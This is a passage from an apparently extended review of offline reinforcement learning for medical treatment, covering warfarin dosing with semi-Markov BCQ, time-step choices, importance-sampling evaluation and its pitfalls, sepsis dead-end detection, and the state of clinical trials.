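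They then trained the three semi-Markov algorithms offline, on datasets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 transitions. The recorded agent chose the second-best option 25% of the time, a random one 10%, 25% or 50% of the time, and the best one otherwise. SBCQ did much better than SDQN and SDDQN on the small datasets, especially when most of the recorded decisions were good. The other two improved with more data but at best matched SBCQ. This comparison tests the batch constraint rather than the treatment of time, because all three algorithms handle time the same way.

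### The warfarin results

The warfarin records come from four randomized trials of stroke prevention: ARISTOTLE, ENGAGE AF, ROCKET AF and RE-LY. After exclusions, 28,444 patients remained, with an average of 27 decisions over 605 days. The test set was half of the ARISTOTLE patients.

Because INR is measured only at visits, Fatemi and colleagues estimated the daily values by linear interpolation between readings, a method Rosendaal and colleagues proposed in 1993. They considered this unreliable for gaps longer than 90 days, so they split the record there. They also split records at adverse events and dropped any piece with fewer than ten decisions.

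The fixed-step comparison was BCQ with daily steps, which used interpolated INRs in the states as well as the rewards. It mostly recommended keeping the current dose. SBCQ's recommendations varied more and went in roughly the same directions as the clinicians', with a slight tendency towards raising the dose.

Fatemi and colleagues attributed the daily version's behaviour to the invented rows, nearly all of which are labelled "maintain dose." With an average of 27 real decisions in 605 days, at least 95% of the daily rows would be "maintain." If the daily version used SBCQ's threshold of 0.2, BCQ's mask would have removed dose changes in most states, whatever their Q-values. The interpolated states also contain information from the future, since the value for day 5 may depend on a reading from day 30.

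So the experiment shows that this way of filling in days works badly, but not that semi-Markov targets are necessary for warfarin. Comparing SBCQ with BCQ at one step per visit would have been more informative, because that baseline needs no invented states or decisions and differs from SBCQ only in $\rho$ and $\gamma^k$. Fatemi and colleagues tested such a baseline in the maze but not on the patients. They also did not state the discount factor for warfarin. At 0.99 per day, discounting would leave 79% of future value across an average gap and 40% across 90 days, whereas one step per visit would leave 99% in both cases.

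The other warfarin result is that SBCQ overestimated returns by nearly ten times less than SDDQN, measured by comparing each algorithm's Q-values with the returns in the test patients' records. SBCQ's error was also fairly constant along patients' records. However, the recorded returns came from the clinicians' treatment, while a Q-value estimates the return from following the learned policy, so a policy that really was better would also have Q-values above the recorded returns. SDDQN's excess was large enough to look like error, but the comparison can't show how much of SBCQ's smaller excess is error and how much is improvement. A constant error is harmless if it is the same for all seven options, but an average over patients doesn't show whether it is.

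Neither result shows that SBCQ would keep patients in range for longer. Its resemblance to clinicians suggests that it avoids gross mistakes, but BCQ's mask builds in much of that resemblance. To choose among models, Fatemi and colleagues estimated each policy's TTR from the observed TTR of the patients whose clinicians had agreed with it most closely. Those patients may simply have been stable, in which case both the clinician and the policy would keep the dose unchanged. For the test patients, they reported the options chosen and the overestimation, but no TTR.

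The reward has its own weaknesses. Two INR readings of 2.5 taken 60 days apart count as 60 good days, even if the INR reached 4 in between. An INR of 1.9 and an INR of 6 both receive a reward of 0, although they carry very different risks, so a slight preference for higher doses is not obviously safe. Strokes and bleeds carry no separate penalty. They reduce the total reward only by ending the record, and a record cut at a 90-day gap ends in the same way.

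### Later tests of fixed steps

Few researchers have followed this approach. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had converted their data to fixed time steps. Only one, the 2024 follow-up to the warfarin study, explicitly modelled irregular decision times. The review isn't exhaustive, since it omits the 2022 paper. It also cites several sepsis studies in which the step length affected the results, including *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

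Frost and colleagues first examined how fixed windows affect records of insulin infusions in intensive care. The median delay between a nurse measuring high glucose and raising the insulin was 14 minutes, so both events usually fall in the same window. A common precaution is to pair each window's treatment with the previous window's measurements, but this makes the glucose reading that prompted the change look like its result. Even with one-hour windows, this reversal affected over 70% of the pairs of glucose readings and insulin changes.

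They then ran a trial on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, with 10 minutes to 2 hours between insulin decisions. They trained the same three algorithms on the original data, on data grouped into 2-hour or 4-hour windows, and on a version that recorded each held dose as a series of separate 10-minute decisions. For the two algorithms that use Q-values, the original timing gave the best policies. With 4-hour windows, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data. Splitting held doses into 10-minute decisions also made the policies worse, though by less. This supports Fatemi and colleagues' objection to daily steps, because the simulator supplied real glucose values every 10 minutes and only the decisions were invented.

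The 4-hour windows were a harsh test because each merged between three and four decisions on average. The simulated gaps between decisions were also random, whereas in a clinic they depend on the patient.

Frost and Harris came closer to making the comparison that the warfarin study lacked. They collected 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients, kept their real timing, and trained two algorithms with a discount of either 0.95 per decision or 0.999 per minute, using the same inputs and networks. The two kinds of discounting produced different policies, and a semi-Markov policy had the highest estimated return.

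This is evidence that the discount matters on real records, but it doesn't test the full method. The two discounts are equal only when decisions are about 51 minutes apart, so the policies also had different planning horizons. The reward was a score for the next glucose reading rather than a sum over the interval, so more frequent checks still added more rewards to a patient's record.

### When visit times depend on the patient

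In an SMDP, the length of an option can depend on the patient's state and the treatment. But the warfarin policy chooses only the dose, and the clinic decides when the patient returns. Frost and colleagues note that clinicians may act within minutes when a patient deteriorates and wait hours when the patient is stable. If warfarin clinics similarly bring unstable patients back sooner, the time between visits contains information about the patient that the state may lack.

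It also means a dose's Q-value includes the effect of the follow-up that usually came with it. Suppose clinicians recheck patients within a week of a large dose increase but wait a month after leaving the dose unchanged. The estimated value of a large increase then depends partly on the early recheck, which lets a clinician correct an excessive dose. A clinic that adopted the recommended doses but saw every patient monthly could get worse results than the Q-values imply.

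In *Time After Time*, Wald, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate what would happen if the timing of treatment also changed. Their method, Earliest Disagreement Q-Evaluation, starts from a moment in a patient's record and samples when the new policy would next treat. It then moves ahead to that time or to the next recorded treatment, whichever comes first, and uses the estimated value at that point as its target. These jumps are shorter when treatment is more frequent.

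In a simulation where the policy under study treated patients ten times faster than the policy that produced the data, Wald and colleagues' method had a normalized error of 0.22, compared with 0.31 for a fixed-step method. Their method needs records that contain treatment timings like those of the policy under study. It also assumes, roughly, that no unrecorded factor influences both when patients receive treatment and how they fare. A clinician who books an early visit because a patient looks frail would violate that assumption if the record doesn't mention frailty. They tested the method only in simulations.

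Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, made the timing of clinical contacts part of the policy. Each of their options specifies a treatment rule and when the next contact should happen, and the total number of contacts is limited. Because a patient can deteriorate between contacts, the method adds a safety margin to the limit it checks at each contact. In theory, the margin should grow with the time between contacts, but in the experiments they kept it constant for numerical stability.

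They tested this on a simulated sepsis patient with eight contacts and a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L. With an algorithm that enforces safety limits, 100% of runs were safe when the policy chose the timing, compared with 0.6% when the contacts were evenly spaced. Adaptive timing was less useful without such limits. With one unconstrained algorithm, it raised the share of safe runs from 0 to 26% but worsened the average SOFA score from 8.25 to 8.92. The main simulator represented a single patient, and the policies learned by interacting with it, so these experiments did not test the main difficulty of offline learning.

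That difficulty grows when a policy can choose times as well as doses, because past patients cover a smaller share of the possible plans. In *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization*, Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus (2026) argue that records practically cannot cover every plan in continuous time. Their method, SigCTO, learns a model of how patients respond and searches for the treatment plan with the lowest predicted cost, adding a penalty where the model's predictions are likely to differ from real responses. The penalty has a similar purpose to BCQ's mask, but it discourages poorly supported plans instead of excluding them. In drug simulators, SigCTO found plans with lower true costs than the comparison methods did. But it fixes the whole plan in advance, whereas a warfarin policy can respond to each new INR.

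## Judging a treatment policy without trying it on patients

Most of the sepsis policies described so far were scored with weighted importance sampling (WIS), which weights each patient by a product of ratios, one per decision. In the earlier three-patient example, a ratio of 2 at each of three steps gave one patient a weight of 8. Over the 18 steps of a full sepsis record, the same ratio would give a weight of 262,144. A few patients can therefore account for almost the whole estimate, however many the dataset contains.

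Effective sample size (ESS) measures how far this has gone:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

With equal weights, ESS is simply the number of patients. With weights of 8, 1 and 1 it is 100/66, or about 1.5.

The ESS can be nearly as low in real studies. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee (2026) evaluated a language-model policy on 500 patients and reported an ESS of 1.9. One patient accounted for about two-thirds of the total weight, even though Lee had capped the single-step ratios. The cap affected 47% of those ratios.

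The effective sample size (ESS) can be low even when patient records are short. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied drug choices after stroke, with only two decisions per patient, and found an ESS of 0.21% of the cohort. Clinicians gave one of the six treatments to 59% of patients and another to under 2%, so a policy that favours a rare treatment matches few records.

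In sepsis, a low ESS also tends to push scores upwards. Most patients survive, so an estimate based on one or two patients will usually be based on survivors and come out close to the maximum. A researcher who tries many policies and keeps the one with the highest WIS score is likely to pick a policy whose score is inflated in this way.

### WIS and ESS at four step lengths

Sun and Tang saw this pattern in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (November 2025). They ran a pipeline similar to the 2020 encoder study's on 18,377 intensive care stays, with time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a score is roughly an estimated survival percentage. The clinicians scored 94.09, while the candidate policies had WIS scores close to 100 where ESS was small and lower scores as ESS rose.

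To compare policies fairly, they tested each one on data at all four step lengths. For example, an 8-hour policy applied to 2-hour data repeats its choice four times. They also trained BCQ with two ways of estimating how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. One used a fixed nearest-neighbour model, which finds similar recorded states and counts the treatments given in them. The other trained a neural network to estimate these probabilities alongside the Q-values.

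The nearest-neighbour version was more stable. Its ESS fell below the chosen minimum in 2 of 16 tests, compared with 9 of 16 for the neural-network version. The nearest-neighbour policies learned at 1 and 2 hours did best overall. Part of this advantage may come from the evaluation, because Sun and Tang used nearest-neighbour models for the behaviour policy in all the WIS estimates they reported, which probably favours policies trained with the same kind of model. They used these models because the neural-network model gave a low ESS.

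A neural-network policy learned at 8 hours scored highest on the 2-hour data, at 96.88. Its effective sample size (ESS) was 2.19, from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays. Its 95% interval, 91.58 to 99.89, includes the clinicians' score, and the policy ranked last of the eight tested on that data under fitted Q-evaluation. The 2-hour nearest-neighbour policy scored 95.16 with an ESS of 81. This is still weak evidence, because 81 typical patients would include about five deaths and the policy's interval also includes the clinicians' score.

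There is no standard minimum for ESS. Sun and Tang chose different minimums by hand for different step lengths, because shorter steps put more factors into each weight. For the nearest-neighbour policies, the minimums ranged from 40 at 1 hour to 275 at 8 hours.

### Errors that ESS does not detect

ESS depends only on how evenly the weights are spread, and evenly spread weights can still be wrong. The denominator of each ratio is an estimate of the probability that clinicians would choose the treatment. If the estimate is 0.4 and the true probability is 0.5, the ratio is 25% too high. Repeated over 18 steps, that error makes the patient's weight about 55 times too large.

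Unrecorded reasons for treatment cause a different error. Suppose a patient looks much worse than the measurements suggest, so the doctor gives a high dose of vasopressor. If such patients die more often, the drug looks harmful in the data, and a policy that avoids it looks good. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to account for unrecorded factors, which is to assume a limit on how strongly they could affect the result and then calculate the range of policy values consistent with that limit. If the range is wide, those factors could explain the apparent benefit. The limit is a judgement, because the records contain no direct evidence about those factors.

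Changing the estimator doesn't remove confounding either. Because the effective sample size in the stroke data was low, Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation on 44,894 patients from a South Korean registry. The learned policy appeared better than the physicians' by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). The reward combined disability at three months with a penalty for early deterioration, and both depend heavily on the stroke's initial severity. When Rhee predicted these outcomes without treatment information and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted results, the policy's advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

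Subtracting a prediction made from baseline data should change both policies' values equally, so the gap between them should stay the same. The smaller gap suggests that the original estimate counted differences in severity as an effect of treatment, although the adjusted reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery. Rhee calls the adjustment a stress test, not a causal remedy. Sepsis rewards based on survival also depend on how ill patients were at the start, so they could have the same problem.

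### Looking for treatments to avoid

A year after the encoder comparison, Ghassemi and three co-authors asked which treatments to avoid rather than which is best. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian et al., 2021), they called reinforcement-learning estimates of optimal policies "largely unreliable in healthcare" because nobody can try the alternatives. They looked instead for dead-ends, states from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

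Their method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The resulting Q-value, $Q_D(s,a)$, is minus the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$. A value of −0.8 means that the patient has an 80% chance of dying even if every later decision is the best possible. The policy must then obey

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

so it may choose this treatment at most 20% of the time. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading directly to death or a dead-end, $Q_D$ can't be higher than −0.8, which is why the rule guarantees at least that much avoidance. The guarantee requires exact Q-values, whereas the researchers had estimates from a neural network. At a true dead-end the limit is zero for all 25 treatments, so the rule is only useful before a patient gets there.

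A second network learns $Q_R$, the highest achievable probability of survival, and the method raises a flag only when both networks indicate danger. If every patient either dies or recovers, $Q_R$ should equal $1 + Q_D$, so the second network checks for estimation error but does not add independent evidence.

*Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* (2022), a Microsoft Research post by Fatemi, Killian and Ghassemi, says the method provably needs exponentially less data than standard ones. This reduction is less obvious than it sounds, because $Q_D$ assumes the best possible treatment at every later step, and learning it exactly therefore takes much of the same knowledge as learning an optimal policy. The practical advantage may be that a warning can still be correct despite errors that would change which treatment ranks first.

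Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III and tested it on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. They raised a red flag on a treatment when its $Q_D$ was below −0.25 and its $Q_R$ below 0.75, and on a patient's state when the median values over all 25 treatments were below the same thresholds. Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged over 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it identified 2.7% of non-survivors as in a dead-end, with 0.2% false positives.

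If the 24-hour rates applied to the whole test set, there would be about 34 flags for patients who died and 16 for patients who lived. A red flag is therefore a serious warning, but it is far from proof that death is unavoidable. The thresholds also support this, since an estimated 25% risk of death is far from certainty. Most deaths would have no flag a day ahead.

The researchers also aligned 151 patients by the time of their first red or yellow flag (yellow is a looser warning). Survivors and non-survivors looked similar before the flag and diverged after it. Fatemi and colleagues took this as evidence against an inherent difference between the groups, and suggested that treatment may play a role in entering dead-ends. But sorting patients by whether they eventually died would produce some divergence even if treatment made no difference. Nobody showed that avoiding the flagged treatments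 would have saved anyone. The researchers also did not validate the method on data from another hospital or have clinicians review the treatments it advised against.

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the warnings more cautious. Their version estimates a distribution of outcomes for each treatment and judges it by the average of the worst ones, such as the worst 10%. They also added a penalty that lowers the values of treatments with little support in the data. On 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, the new version gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. Accuracy at separating non-survivors from survivors rose from 0.66 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance.

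The focus on worst cases may not explain much of that gain. When the only outcomes are death and survival, the worst 10% of outcomes are all deaths once the risk of death reaches 10%. With exact estimates, the worst-case measure would multiply each risk by ten, up to a maximum of 1, and rank patients no better than the risk itself. Adding only the penalty to the original method raised its accuracy to 0.77, and estimating distributions without the penalty gave the same figure. Both changes therefore probably helped mainly by improving how the networks learned. Flags also came earlier for survivors. The authors acknowledged that more caution means more false alarms, and they made no causal claims.

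Ghassemi has described these systems as aids to clinicians. "Human clinicians are who we want making decisions about care," she said in an MIT News article, Zewe's *Research Marzyeh Ghassemi*. She added that the model could supply guardrails based on the outcomes of 19,000 patients. In a Microsoft Research video interview, *Dead-end Discovery*, she, Fatemi and Killian discussed how the model might alert a human decision-maker to risky choices. The Microsoft Research post warns against clinical use without further testing and notes that nobody had studied how the warnings would affect clinicians' care or patients' outcomes.

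### Comparing warfarin clinics

Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024), including Ghassemi, avoided importance sampling in *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, the follow-up to the semi-Markov warfarin study. They warned that importance sampling and informal comparisons of doses with outcomes can both give over-optimistic results. The 2020 encoder study had relied on weighted importance sampling (WIS) for all its policy rankings.

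Petch and colleagues trained an SBCQ policy on 22,502 patients from three trials and tested it on 5,730 patients from a fourth, RE-LY, who attended 903 centres in 44 countries. They measured how closely each centre's doses matched the policy's recommendations, then used regression to test whether centres with closer agreement had better results, adjusting for characteristics of the patients, centres and countries. Comparing centres is less vulnerable to one common bias, in which the sickest patients within a hospital get the most unusual doses. However, it requires data from many centres, which MIMIC-III doesn't have.

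Each 10% rise in agreement was associated with a 6.78 percentage point increase in time in therapeutic range (TTR) and an 11% lower rate of stroke, systemic embolism or major bleeding (hazard ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.81 to 0.98 in the paper's table). The interval's upper limit is 1.00 in the abstract, which doesn't fit the reported p-value of 0.015.

A simple dosing rule did almost as well. It leaves the dose alone when the INR is between 2 and 3. Otherwise it changes the dose by 10% or 15%, and it also pauses treatment when the INR is very high. Each 10% rise in agreement with this rule was associated with 6.10% more TTR and a hazard ratio of 0.90. The intervals for the two TTR results overlap. The learned policy was much more aggressive, recommending a change of more than 20% in 63% of cases where the INR was below 1.5. The results differ little, and the simple rule has the advantage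 of being easy to check.

Centres that dose warfarin well might provide better care in general. To test this, Petch and colleagues looked at 9,467 RE-LY patients who took dabigatran, a drug that doesn't need INR-guided dosing. If general quality explained the result, these patients should also have done better at centres whose warfarin dosing agreed with the policy. The hazard ratio was 0.96, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.02, so there was no clear association.

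This makes general quality a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the interval still allows a 10% reduction and overlaps the one for warfarin. The check also wouldn't detect advantages specific to warfarin care, such as better advice on diet or more reliable follow-up. Agreement could also result from good control instead of causing it, the same problem as in the 2022 study's TTR estimates. A centre with many stable patients would probably have high agreement and high TTR whether or not the recommendations helped. Petch and colleagues built a policy that never changes the dose, which could have helped measure this effect, but the main text gives no TTR result for it.

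Petch and colleagues also argued that their data contained everything clinicians routinely use to manage warfarin, but that doesn't cover everything that affects the INR. In *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues (2025) list dietary vitamin K among the influences on dose and attribute 40–50% of the variation in dose between patients to two genes. Petch and colleagues had genetic data for some patients but left it out so that the policy would work in ordinary clinics.

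Adding patient features such as age, ethnicity and other medicines did not help. The version with these features had a TTR figure of 6.49%, compared with 6.78% for the version that used only INRs and doses. Petch and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which the network learns links between patient characteristics and INR that don't hold in another trial. Context features had helped prediction in the 2020 sepsis study, but that study tested its encoders only on patients from the same hospital.

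### Tests in hospitals

Petch and colleagues called for a randomized trial before anyone adopts their policy. Trial evidence is also scarce in the wider warfarin literature. Of the 14 machine-learning studies that Fülöp and colleagues reviewed, 11 were retrospective. Only three reported any safety outcomes, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, found that the field as a whole has many policies but little evidence from interventions. Zhao also pointed out that clinicians may accept, change or ignore a recommendation, so a trial tests the policy and its users together.

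One learned policy for sepsis addresses a question that a trial is now testing. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reviews a 2025 study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026), the policy recommended starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. *ABC's of AI* (2026) urged caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier evidence would suggest. Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04.

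The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a randomized comparison at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin at a low threshold, equivalent to a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, and a high threshold of 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. A lower death rate with the low threshold would support earlier treatment, but it wouldn't validate the learned policy, which decides when to start vasopressin for each patient individually.

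The AI Clinician has moved from old records to live ones. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a study of 64 participants, including doctors and patients, in which intensive care doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time. Find Trial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study by Imperial College London with 15 planned participants. Studies of this size can show whether the software works on a ward and whether doctors find its advice sensible, but they are too small to measure an effect on deaths.

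Researchers can test lower-risk uses more easily. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, ran a pilot study of a system that adapts rehabilitation after prostate surgery. Drug dosing software can also be tested in a randomized trial, whatever method it uses. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) compared an AI system with senior physicians in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Among 149 adults at three centres, the system did no worse than the physicians, according to Epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025). A warfarin trial could use a similar design, with time in therapeutic range (TTR) as its main outcome, but would need far more patients to detect a difference in strokes or bleeds.
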